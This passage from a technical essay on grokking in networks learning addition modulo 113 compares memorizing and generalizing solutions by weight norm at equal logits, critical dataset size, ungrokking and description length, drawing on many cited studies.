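The part assigned to generalizing gives the right answer for every sum, although the table contains no rule for addition. The method supplies that rule by fitting cosines that depend only on a + b − c. The fit therefore averages over all 113 pairs with the same sum. About 30% of those pairs are in the table, and they all have the same right answer.

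Varma and colleagues found large negative logits on training pairs in the memorizing part of some mixed networks, and they think this overlap is the probable cause. They used the split mainly for exploration and a few supplementary results. One of these is the run in which the Fourier part overtook the memorizing part by step 1,500. Because that result relies on the split, the true crossover probably came later.

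The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues involves similar averaging, but a lookup table is less likely to score well on it. Suppose the table gives logits of 15, enough for a training loss below 0.0001. If we keep only the five key frequencies, the right answer still comes first on almost every pair, seen or unseen. But the margins are so small that the loss is about 4.3, not much better than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly. Nanda and colleagues also measured accuracy under the same restriction and took its early rise as a sign that the network could generalize before it had removed the noise. The calculation weakens that evidence, since a lookup table could also produce high restricted accuracy, but it leaves the evidence from restricted loss largely intact.

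### Networks with only one solution

For their main comparison, Varma and colleagues trained separate networks instead of splitting one. To get a network that only memorizes, they replaced all the training answers with random ones, which left no rule to find. They assume that by the end of training, this network's entire weight norm is used for memorization. Weight decay makes this plausible because it shrinks weights that do nothing useful.

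They trained networks on large parts of the table to obtain generalization alone, and checked that more than 95% of the norm of the logits came from the 56 cosines. Most networks that pass this check probably generalize by Fourier features, but a lookup table of all 12,769 sums would also pass. A table that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one is almost exactly an equal mixture of all 56 cosines. Counting the frequencies would distinguish the two, since the generalizing network in the running example uses only five.

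The check would also reject some networks that have memorized nothing. If a network follows the Pizza's formula, the cosines miss about 19% of the variation in its logits, and this remainder would look like memorization. The networks that pass are therefore mostly ones whose output resembles the Clock's.

### Mixing in wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, showed that a single network can memorize and generalize at the same time. They trained networks with 500 neurons to add modulo 97 on half of the pairs, and replaced the answers to 35% of the training pairs with random ones, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the random answers, and nearly 100% on unseen pairs.

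They then scored each neuron by how closely its weights follow a single wave. The score divides the sum of the fourth powers of the frequencies' strengths by the square of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if the neuron uses one frequency and 1/97 if it uses all of them equally. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, and Doshi and colleagues removed them one at a time from either end:

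- When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell. It stayed high on unseen pairs and on training pairs with true answers.
- When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, accuracy fell on unseen pairs and on training pairs with true answers. It stayed high on the corrupted pairs.

This is the clearest separation of the two solutions inside one network. It assumes that each neuron belongs mainly to one solution, and the two groups of scores support that assumption. It shows that the low-scoring neurons did not hold a full second copy of the training set. If they had, the network would still have got the true training sums right after losing the high-scoring neurons. The low-scoring neurons mostly stored the exceptions, so this network does not have two sufficient explanations for the true sums, which the canon requires.

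With enough weight decay, the network also stopped giving the corrupted answers. It first fitted the whole training set and generalized, then its training accuracy fell to about 65% as it began giving the true sums for the corrupted pairs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect modulo 113, with 80% of the pairs in training and random answers for a tenth of those. Without weight decay, the network in that study fitted everything but failed on unseen pairs. With a little weight decay, it fitted everything and generalized, and with five times as much, it generalized but no longer gave the random answers. Doshi and colleagues' network, by contrast, generalized without weight decay.

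### Whether random answers can stand in for true sums

A network that memorizes random answers may store them differently from how the memorizing part of a network trained on true sums stores its answers. This is a weakness of using random answers to separate the two solutions, because the ranking requires the memorizing part of the network trained on true sums.

Wang and colleagues found that, early in training, the network's loss falls faster on randomly labelled pairs than on true sums. Liu and Lu (2026) had recorded the same effect in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, and Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. At the start of training, two pairs with a number in common, such as 100 + 50 and 100 + 51, produce similar activity in the network. If they also have the same answer, a weight change that helps with one helps with the other. True sums never match in this way,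 because adding different numbers to 100 gives different answers. With random labels, each pair shares a number in the same position with 224 others, and about two of those have the same answer by chance.

True sums are thus unusually hard to memorize by resemblance. Wang and colleagues derive the advantage of random answers only for the early steps of training, when the weights are small, and they measure speed rather than weight norm. If that advantage lasted to the end of training, a network that memorized random answers would need a smaller weight norm than one that memorized true sums.

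The symmetry of addition has the opposite effect. A network that ignores order can store 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 as one fact. In a random 30% of the table, this would reduce the number of facts from about 3,830 to about 3,260. Random answers destroy the symmetry, so a network trained on them has to treat the two orders separately and may need more weight. The net effect of the two differences is unknown.

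The timing also differs. Varma and colleagues measured random-answer networks at the end of training, after weight decay had removed what it could. In the running example, the memorizing solution is strongest around epoch 1,400 and then gives way to the Fourier solution. In Tian's account, a network at that early stage still uses nearly random features. Its weights may store the sums less efficiently than they would after longer training.

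### Signs of a bad separation

A proposed split can be checked against the definitions of the two solutions. A generalizing part should do equally well on seen and unseen pairs, and a memorizing part should do no better than chance on unseen pairs, except for mirror images of seen ones. If a supposed generalizing part does better on the training pairs, it probably contains some memorization. This check works for pruned neurons and separately trained networks. It does not work for the cosine split, because the cosines give the same logits to all pairs with the same sum.

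A bad separation would also distort the measures used for the ranking. A generalizing solution doesn't need larger weights when the training set grows, because it already gives the right answers for the new pairs. If the norm of a supposedly pure generalizing network rose steadily with the number of training pairs, leftover memorization would be a likely cause. Leftover memorization would also lengthen the network's description with every added pair and add many weak frequencies to the few key ones. The number of representations counted would then depend heavily on the threshold for ignoring weak frequencies.

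None of these signs would reveal whether a network that purely memorizes random answers is a poor substitute for one that memorizes true sums. Networks that memorize true sums would allow a direct comparison, and Varma and colleagues made some by further training networks that had learned the whole table on as few as 390 pairs. When the set was small enough, the networks lost their ability to generalize but still answered every training pair correctly. If these networks needed a different weight norm from random-answer networks to produce the same logits on the same number of pairs, the random-answer results would give the wrong norm for the memorizing solution.

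## Ranking by weight norm

Comparing the weight norms of two networks can mislead, because a network can raise its norm just by becoming more confident in answers it already gives. The ranking should instead compare the norm each solution requires to produce logits of a given size. The generalizing solution requires a smaller norm than the memorizing one if the network trained on enough sums, but a larger one if it trained on only a few.

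### Norm at equal logits

After a network has fitted its training pairs, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its logits. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. The norm at the end of training therefore depends partly on the strength of weight decay, and the same solution can end up with different norms.

Suppose networks A and B each have two layers of weights with a ReLU between them. A has a weight norm of 30 and produces a logit of 10 for the right answer, while B has a norm of 40 and produces a logit of 40. A has the smaller norm as it stands, but B has the smaller norm at equal logits. Doubling every weight in such a network multiplies its logits by four, so A would need a norm of 60 to match B's logit.

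Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency. A solution is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same norm, or the same logits with a smaller norm. In their formal analysis, they compare norms at a fixed average logit, because the ratio of logit to norm changes with scale. For A, that ratio is one third at a norm of 30 and two thirds at a norm of 60.

Efficiency affects training through weight decay. If a network contains both solutions and they give the same logits on the training pairs, the network can weaken one and strengthen the other without changing its training loss. But the weight norm does change, so weight decay favours the more efficient solution. An observer who ranks by norm therefore has a reason to prefer the lower-norm solution, because training is more likely to leave it in place. This reason is weaker for a network trained without weight decay.

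How far the balance shifts depends on how fast a solution's squared norm grows with its logits. If doubling the logits more than doubles the squared norm, a mixture gives the lowest total squared norm for the same logits, with the more efficient solution taking the larger share. Otherwise, using the most efficient solution alone gives the lowest total. Varma and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the solutions have separate weights. In their small simulation of grokking, the memorizing solution had twice the norm of the generalizing one at equal logits, and doubling the logits multiplied the squared norm by about 3.2. With these values, their formula gives the generalizing solution eight times the memorizing solution's share of the logits.

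When the generalizing solution was the less efficient one in the simulation, the test loss never fell. When the network learned both solutions equally quickly, the test loss fell at once. In this model, efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, and the test loss falls late because the network learns the generalizing solution more slowly.

### Why the number of examples matters

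If a network has memorized 1,000 sums and we add one more to its training set, it will probably get the new sum wrong at first. It then has to change its weights to store the sum, which increases their norm. A network that generalizes doesn't need this change. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorizing solutions become less efficient as the training set grows, while generalizing solutions stay equally efficient.

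They also argue that an extra example cannot, on average, make a network more efficient. If the network trained on the larger set were more efficient, it would also do better on the smaller set, so training on the smaller set should have produced it. This argument assumes that training gets close to the best solution, but the differences between their runs show that it often doesn't.

Memorizing a handful of sums should require very little weight norm. If the norm needed to memorize rises with every example while the norm needed to generalize stays the same, the two are equal at some number of examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. In an invented example, if each memorized sum added one unit to the squared norm and the generalizing solution had a squared norm of 1,500, the critical dataset size would be 1,500. The actual increase need not be linear. On a task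 with few possible inputs, even the full table might be too small to reach the critical size.

Stronger weight decay shrinks both solutions, but it doesn't change which of them needs a smaller weight norm to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical dataset size would be the same at every strength of weight decay.

### Equal-logit curves

Varma and colleagues used addition modulo 113 to test their prediction about efficiency. They studied some networks that only memorized random answers and others that only generalized. They varied the strength of weight decay, the number of training examples and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For each run they recorded the weight norm and the logit of the right answer. They then sorted the runs into six bands by logit and, within each band, plotted the weight norm against the number of training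 examples.

The curves for the memorizing networks rise, so storing more answers at the same logit took a larger norm. The curves for the generalizing networks are flat, which also suggests that these networks contained little leftover memorization.

Individual runs vary widely around these curves. Across all the generalizing networks, a larger norm doesn't clearly go with a larger logit. The relation appears only among runs with the same seed and the same number of examples. Varma and colleagues suspect that different seeds produce different versions of the same algorithm, for instance with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others.

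The memorizing networks vary even more in efficiency, and at the extremes some were more efficient than generalizing ones. The theory predicts this for small training sets, but an unusually good or bad seed could have the same effect. The curves therefore support a ranking only of typical solutions.

Another weakness of the curves is that they use only the logit of the right answer, while the loss depends on how far that logit is above the others. If memorizing and generalizing networks give systematically different logits to wrong answers, two networks in the same band may not be equally confident. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a related measure and say it isn't clear what would work better when there are many possible answers.

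### Ungrokking

The memorizing networks in these curves stored random answers. The networks that Varma and colleagues trained first on the whole table and then on a small part of it could memorize true sums instead. Their generalizing solution still answered all the remaining examples correctly, so they could fit those examples without changing.

Yet when the remaining set was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

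Varma and colleagues only removed training examples, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities that often occurs when networks train on new data. They had also predicted two details that ordinary forgetting doesn't explain, that test accuracy would drop sharply around a particular training set size and that this size would not depend on the strength of weight decay. Both predictions held for addition modulo 113, where the curves for different strengths almost coincide. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tasks that compose permutations, and for most of these the drop again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

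In the runs on addition, networks that started from the generalizing solution ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights and trained on the same examples. This suggests that they had not simply become stuck in a poor solution. Their starting point helped training find a better fit, but they still moved towards memorization.

This is good evidence that the ranking reverses. The memorizing solution stores true sums, as the comparison requires, and the network moves to it during training even though it starts with the generalizing solution. But the experiment shows only which way training moves, and doesn't give the norms of the two solutions at equal logits.

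### Semi-grokking

If the two solutions are about equally efficient, a network might keep both and answer only some of the unseen sums correctly. Varma and colleagues use the term "semi-grokking" for a late rise to partial test accuracy. To look for it, they trained networks from random starting weights on 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, with 10 seeds for each size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. In one example, test accuracy reached 83%.

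The low count is weak evidence of how common such mixtures are at the critical size. Varma and colleagues chose training sets somewhat larger than their estimate of that size, because networks take far longer to generalize as the training set shrinks. They relied on chance to produce a few runs in which the generalizing solution was unusually inefficient or the memorizing one unusually efficient.

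Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In the run on 1,532 pairs, the weight norm dropped suddenly as test accuracy rose from about 55% to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the generalizing solution. They guess many of the networks that still mixed the two solutions would also have generalized fully with more training.

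That guess fits their simplified model. In a ReLU network with two or more layers and no constant terms, doubling the logits at most doubles the squared norm. A lasting mixture therefore minimizes the norm only in special cases, such as a two-layer network whose solutions are equally efficient. Stronger evidence against the model would be mixtures of solutions with clearly unequal efficiency that persisted however long training continued.

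The two experiments give different values for the critical dataset size. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had first learned the whole table settled at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point and the course of training affect which versions of the solutions a network finds. A network trained on the whole table may have found a more efficient generalizing solution, which needs fewer examples to beat memorization.

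The disagreement makes little difference for the running example, whose training set of about 3,830 pairs is nearly twice the larger figure and about four times the smaller.

Some later work uses the term "critical" differently. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) defines the critical size as the amount of data below which networks do not generalize, and puts it at about 25% of the table, which would be about 3,190 pairs modulo 113. Its networks were trained for at most 30,000 iterations. The run on 1,532 pairs used 12% of the table and still generalized after roughly 18 million epochs, so the 25% figure is more likely a limit on what a network can learn in a short run than the point at which the two solutions are equally efficient.

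### What happens to the norm during training

Most later studies follow the weight norm of one network as it trains. They show how the norm changes while one solution replaces the other, but the logits usually change at the same time.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tracked 20 networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Fourteen of them showed a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. All 14 had a smaller weight norm when they reached 95% test accuracy than when they first reached 99% training accuracy. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.31 and 0.54.

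Kataria did not match the logits at the two moments, so the result doesn't show that generalizing takes 42% of the norm that memorizing takes. A network that has just memorized its examples may also carry weights that it doesn't need. In a run that Varma and colleagues examined, the norm was already falling between steps 200 and 1,500, while the logits they assigned to both solutions were rising. They suggest that the network was removing irrelevant weights, so part of the fall in norm can happen without any switch between solutions.

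In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) gives a case where a single run comes closer to a fair comparison. He uses squared error, which is zero only if the network's outputs equal the target values exactly. He proves that, with extremely weak weight decay and extremely small steps, a network that has fitted its training examples moves in the direction that reduces its norm fastest while keeping the loss close to zero. The outputs on the training examples therefore stay almost fixed as the norm falls.

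His smallest example is a model that multiplies each of two numbers by its own weight and adds the results. It trains on the single fact 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at −1 and 1, move to about 0 and 2, and then slide to about 1 and 1. Both of these later pairs give the right answer for 1 + 1, but for 3 + 5, weights of 0 and 2 give 10, while weights of 1 and 1 give 8. The solution that generalizes has the smaller squared norm, 2 instead of 4.

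Musat also simulated this process for addition modulo 37, using 70% of the distinct pairs. The training loss was zero throughout, while test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The simulation compares the generalizing solution with the memorizing solution it started from, which may not be the most efficient one available. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the solution with the smallest norm generalizes, and evidence from ungrokking suggests that it doesn't if the training set is small enough. Finally, the networks in the running example don't use squared error, so they can keep raising their logits after fitting the training examples.

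### Holding the norm fixed

The falling norm could be a cause of generalization or only a side effect. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this on networks that added modulo 59. Without intervention, these networks generalized when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. That figure hardly changed as the share of pairs used for training varied from 30% to 65%, which is consistent with a generalizing solution that doesn't need a larger norm to fit more examples.

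Truong and colleagues then let the networks memorize their examples and rescaled all the weights after every further step, so that the total norm stayed at a chosen value. These are the median times to generalization at the lowest learning rate they used:

| Norm held at | Share of the usual norm | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 |
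| 71.0 | 130% | 27,925 |

Over most of this range, each additional 10% of the usual norm roughly doubled the time to generalize. But nearly all the networks generalized within 30,000 steps, even at the highest norm. At a norm of 71.0, none had generalized by step 20,000. An earlier version of the experiment stopped at that step, which made it seem that a high norm prevents generalization altogether. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

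The experiment shows that the norm affects how soon a network generalizes, but it doesn't compare the efficiency of the two solutions. It also confirms that raw norm is a poor basis for a ranking, since networks generalized with norms as different as 46.4 and 71.0.

With weight decay at or above a certain strength, nearly all of Kataria's networks generalized, while fewer than 60% did at the weakest setting. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a critical strength. This would conflict with Varma and colleagues' view that the strength of weight decay does not determine which solution a network ends up with. But Kataria stopped at 150,000 steps, and at least some of the networks that failed to generalize may just have needed more steps.

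Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point to a different way norm could affect timing. They study the effective learning rate, which is the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. A step of a given length is twice as large relative to the weights when their norm is 40 as when it is 80. A falling norm could therefore speed up the learning of new features regardless of which solution needs the smaller norm.

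Truong and colleagues also varied the learning rate to separate the two effects. At the highest norm, raising the learning rate eightfold cut the time from 27,925 steps to 16,893. Raising the norm by about half, from 46.4 to 71.0, made the time nearly 19 times as long. If only the ratio of step size to norm mattered, the eightfold change in learning rate should have had a much larger effect than the change in norm. However, the effective learning rate is exact only for networks whose output doesn't change when all their weights are rescaled. The networks in this test didn't have that property, and the effective learning rate may explain more in networks that do.

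### Generalizing while the norm rises

Singh and colleagues found networks that generalized without weight decay while their weight norm rose. They trained one network to add or subtract modulo 113, then a second on the same operation modulo 107, using the first network's output probabilities as additional targets. With these extra targets, the second network generalized from as little as 20% of the pairs. They conclude that generalizing solutions don't need to have small norms, and present this as evidence against Varma and colleagues' account.

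The result shows that generalization doesn't require a falling norm. It doesn't show that memorizing is more efficient, because Singh and colleagues compared the network's final norm with its norm at the start of training, when it had not memorized anything and produced no useful logits. The second network also learned partly from one that had already generalized, so its own examples alone didn't determine which of the two solutions it learned.

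Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, obtained a rising norm without such help. They trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs and no weight decay. They traced the usual failure to generalize without weight decay to rounding errors. The standard formula for converting logits to probabilities sums their exponentials. When the right answer's logit is about 16 or more above the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other terms away. The computed loss for that pair is then exactly zero, and training on the pair no longer strengthens the right answer.

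Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax formula with a function that grows more slowly. The networks then generalized without weight decay, while their norm rose substantially. They attribute the rise to growing confidence after a network has fitted its examples, when most of each training step scales up the logits, usually by enlarging the weights. Because the logits grow too, efficiency can rise along with the norm. An experiment would contradict Varma and colleagues' ranking only if it showed a generalizing network with a larger norm than a memorizing one at equal logits, on a training set well above the critical size.

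These results count more against weight decay as the explanation of grokking. Varma and colleagues call their reliance on it the biggest limitation of their account, and suggest that ordinary training has some other tendency that also favours the generalizing solution. Truong and colleagues report that *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) induced grokking by favouring other properties, such as having few non-zero weights, and that the weight norm often grew as the networks generalized. In such cases, efficiency may still rank the two solutions, but an observer can no longer use that ranking to predict which one the network is likely to end up with.

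### The same function with different norms

Two sets of weights can produce identical logits and still have different norms, so equal logits do not completely settle the comparison. For example, if a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, an input of 3 gives 3 after the ReLU and 3 at the output. If the incoming weight is 10 and the outgoing weight is 0.1, the same input gives 30 after the ReLU and again 3 at the output. The two versions agree on every input, but their squared norms are 2 and 100.01.

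We can make the same change to any ReLU neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and any bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In the running example, we could do this separately for each of the 512 neurons. This could give a generalizing network a larger norm than any memorizing network in the experiments without changing its algorithm or answers. A critic could fairly say that raw norm ranks ways of writing down a solution rather than the solutions themselves.

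We can answer this objection by using the smallest norm that such rescaling can produce. For the single neuron, the two weights must multiply to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 1. Weight decay pushes a network towards this balanced version, because it can shrink the larger weight and let the smaller one grow without changing the output. Norms should therefore be roughly comparable between networks trained for a long time with weight decay, as in Varma and colleagues' experiments. They may not be comparable when networks are trained without it, which is another reason for caution about the rising norms that Singh and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues report.

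The remedy works less well for networks with layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Weights before this step can shrink almost to nothing with hardly any effect on the output, so the smallest possible norm is barely informative about them. Truong and colleagues found that in such a network the total norm at the time of generalization varied considerably, while the norm of the last set of weights stayed nearly constant. Those weights come after the normalization and set the size of the logits. A ranking for these networks would have to use only the weights whose size affects the output.

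### The ranking

By weight norm, the generalizing solution in the running example is lower than the memorizing one. This holds under three conditions:

- Both solutions produce equally large logits on the training pairs, in networks of the same design.
- Each solution has the smallest norm that rescaling its layers allows.
- The number of training pairs is well above the critical dataset size.

Well below the critical size, the memorizing solution is lower. Near it, the order can differ from one seed to the next.

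An observer who applies Morgan's canon with this measure would therefore credit the running example's network with the generalizing solution, although psychologists usually rank rote learning below learning a rule. The choice also depends on the number of training pairs, not only on the behaviour to be explained. If the network gives 37 for 100 + 50, the lower explanation is the memorizing solution when it trained on 400 pairs and the generalizing solution when it trained on 3,830.

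## Ranking by description length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated code. Ranking the two solutions by description length requires choosing whether to describe the network's answers, its weights, or a person's explanation of how it works. Both solutions give the same answers to the training pairs, so the length of those answers cannot rank them. The weights of a generalizing network usually compress further than those of a memorizing one. The generalizing solution also has the shorter explanation, if the explanation must be complete enough to derive the answers from it.

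### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints a million 1s needs only a short instruction and the number of repetitions. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the shortest program has to contain the whole record and is about a million bits long.

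Description length depends on the programming language. A translator lets programs in one general-purpose language run in another, so changing the language changes a string's description length by at most the length of the translator. That difference matters little for very long strings, but it may matter for the answers in modular addition, which form a shorter string. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the memorized table, and the memorizing solution would then be the shorter one. An observer therefore has to state the language and should not choose it to favor one of the solutions.

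No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, because the compressed file and its decompressor together reproduce the original. But a file that compresses poorly may still have a much shorter description that the compressor missed.

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, applies the same idea to models of data. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training answers to someone who already has the questions. The sender can transmit a model, then whatever information the model leaves out. The best model makes the whole message shortest. For a neural network, the training loss gives the length of the second part. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits per answer. A network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73, or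 6.82 bits, so the sender saves nothing by using it.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that a lookup table does not shorten the total description. The table leaves no uncertainty about the answers, but it is as long as the answers it replaces.

### The length of the answers

Naming one answer out of 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. The expression (a+b)%113, where % means "take the remainder", has nine characters, so it takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character.

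| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| List of the 3,830 or so training answers | 26,100 |
| The same list, with mirror-image pairs entered once | 22,200 |
| List of all 12,769 answers | 87,100 |
| The same list, with mirror-image pairs entered once | 43,900 |
| (a+b)%113 | 72 |

To use the lists, the receiver must already know which pairs the answers belong to. Specifying which 30% of the pairs are in the training set would take about 11,250 more bits. To use the expression, the receiver must already have a program that can interpret it. Neither requirement changes the contrast that *From Approximation to Emergence* draws between a full table of p² pairs and a single shared operation.

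On the training pairs, though, the memorizing and generalizing solutions are two ways of writing down the same 3,830 answers. The formula (a+b)%113 generates all of them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small whichever solution produced them. Someone who sees only correct sums therefore cannot use the length of their shortest description to tell the two solutions apart.

Unlike true sums, a set of random answers almost never has a description much shorter than the full list. A network that has memorized 3,830 random answers outputs about 26,100 bits of information that no short rule can generate. This is another reason to be cautious about using such networks to study the memorization of true sums.

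The solutions also differ on the other 8,940 or so pairs. The same short expression describes the generalizing solution on every pair. If the memorizing solution's answers to unseen pairs follow no pattern, a complete description needs about 61,000 bits to list those answers, plus more to specify which pairs are in the training set. The generalizing solution therefore has a far shorter complete description, but the canon is used to choose between explanations only on the training pairs.

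### Compressing the weights

An observer has to look inside the network to tell the solutions apart on the training pairs. The running example has at least 200,000 weights, which take up at least 6.4 million bits in the common 32-bit format. That is more than 240 times the length of the listed training answers. Much of what the weights store is noise left over from the random starting values and from training.

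Kolmogorov complexity, taken literally, doesn't separate the memorizing weights from the generalizing ones. The program that trains the network is short, and with the same random seed and the same arithmetic, it produces the same weights every time. It outputs a network that mostly memorizes if we stop it at step 1,400 and one that generalizes if we stop it at step 14,000. Both sets of weights therefore have short descriptions that differ only in the number of steps. A useful ranking needs a code that can't describe the weights by the program that trained them.

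DeMoss and colleagues use a file compressor, which cannot rerun the training. To keep noise from dominating the file size, they simplify the network before compressing it:

1. They replace each table of weights with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns in its rows and columns.
2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. They measure the training loss again and reject the simplified network if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
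4. They compress the accepted version with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the size of the file.

An automatic search repeats these steps with different settings and keeps the smallest file.

The low-rank step can make the description much shorter. A table of 512 by 128 weights has 65,536 numbers. The approximation needs 640 numbers for each pattern, one for every row and column, so ten patterns take about 6,400 numbers. With more than 102 patterns, the approximation is longer than the original, so DeMoss and colleagues keep the full table.

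They trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Their network for addition had the same dimensions as the running example but trained on 20% of the pairs instead of 30%. In networks that generalized, the compressed size rose while the network memorized its examples and fell as it began to generalize. Networks without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size rose and stayed high. The main results use a loss tolerance of 1, which is loose because a loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the right answer. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

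This is the most direct evidence that the generalizing solution has the shorter description in the weights. DeMoss and colleagues also argue that description length captures information that weight norm can miss. Weight decay limits the range of a weight, but a network can still store information in the later decimal places. If a weight lies between 0 and 1 and only steps of 0.01 matter, it holds about 6.6 bits. Halving the range removes one bit, while making the steps ten times finer adds about 3.3.

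### How much depends on the method

Without the simplifying steps, the result nearly disappears. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the original weights with bzip2, the file size barely changed during training, apart from a slight dip around the time of generalization. They attribute this to the noise, which is reasonable because no compressor can shorten random digits. But then the ranking depends on how they remove the noise.

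Rounding alone was not enough either. It produced files about twice as large as the full method did, and in networks trained with weight decay it did not show the rise and fall for subtraction or for addition, the running example's task.

The main curves for the full method come from networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained with weight decay, noise in the weights, and an additional penalty on the number of strong patterns in each table. These networks were the most compressible in the study. Because the penalty pushes networks toward having fewer strong patterns, it may have caused part of the fall in their compressed size.

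The low-rank step may also favour the Fourier solution. A solution with a few key frequencies needs about two patterns per frequency in its embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and a low-rank approximation can keep those and discard the rest. A memorizing solution might have a regularity that this method does not detect, so the measured difference could partly reflect which patterns the method can detect.

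DeMoss and colleagues also used the compressed sizes to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on a network's error on unseen data. The limit is roughly the training error plus the square root of K/(2n), where K is the description length in bits and n is the number of training examples. Training on 20% of the pairs makes n about 2,550, so the limit can only be below 100% if the description is shorter than about 5,100 bits. None of their networks compressed to that size, which DeMoss and colleagues attribute to large networks and little data.

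The order of the two solutions depends only on their relative size, so these vacuous guarantees do not undermine it. But they do not show whether even the generalizing network can be compressed to less than about 17,400 bits, the size of a plain list of its training answers.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Another way to shorten the description is to restrict the weights before training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 with most of its weights restricted to either −1 or 1. The network had nearly the same design as the running example, and it grokked only with weight decay. A few key frequencies stood out in its embedding and logits, though with more noise than in a network with ordinary weights. Networks whose weights could also be 0 gave similar results.

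Li hoped that discrete weights would lead to a discrete algorithm that was easier to understand. Instead, the network appears to have learned much the same waves, and the noise made them harder to read. Li did not establish exactly which algorithm the network used.

The experiment shows that much of the generalizing solution needs only one bit per weight. The attention layer and neurons have about 196,600 weights, which would take about 6.3 million bits in the usual 32-bit format. With two possible values per weight, they take about 196,600 bits, which is still more than twice the length of the full table of answers. The embedding and the final layer kept ordinary weights because Li could not get the network to train when these were restricted too. In 32-bit format, those two layers would need several times as many bits as all the one-bit weights combined.

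The networks restricted to one-bit weights fitted their training data less closely before generalizing, and they generalized in fewer epochs. Li hypothesizes that this is because one-bit weights leave less room for memorization. Li did not test how precisely a memorizing network needs to set its weights, so the experiment does not show how the memorizing and generalizing solutions rank by description length.

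### Counting linear pieces

Other researchers measure complexity without compressing a file. In *Grokking as Compression*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) use the linear mapping number, which estimates how many linear rules would be needed to imitate a network.

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and follows a linear formula within each one. To extend this idea to other networks, Liu and colleagues move from one input to another in 20 equal steps and measure how close each output comes to changing linearly. They do this for all pairs of inputs, then estimate the linear mapping number, which is the number of groups the inputs form when those in the same group share a linear rule. The number is 10 if there are ten equal groups, with perfectly straight paths within each group and no linear connection between groups.

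Liu and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31, using 80% of the pairs. The linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization, then levelled off. Ranking the two solutions by this number gives the same order as ranking them by compression, with the generalizing solution lower. Liu and colleagues interpret the number as information because describing the network would take one linear rule for each group.

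The order depends on where the measurement starts. It was clear when measured from the first hidden layer to the logits. When measured from the embedding or the second hidden layer, the number soon stopped changing and did not track the transition from memorizing to generalizing. The paths were also fairly straight before training, so a low number indicates a simple solution only if the network already fits its examples.

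On another task, which compares two strings of five binary digits, the number fell to about 15, rose to about 20 after generalization, and fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network can handle each digit position with three cases or four, depending on whether it treats 0 and 1 the same way as 1 and 0. If they are right, two solutions can both generalize perfectly but have different description lengths.

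### The local learning coefficient

A solution also needs fewer bits if its weights don't have to be set precisely. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely they must be set. Of all the small changes we could make to a trained network's weights, only a share keep the loss within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, that share shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The share of weight settings in this range is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. Each additional weight that affects the loss in the same way adds ½ to λ, while a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A smaller λ means that more weight settings near the solution work almost as well.

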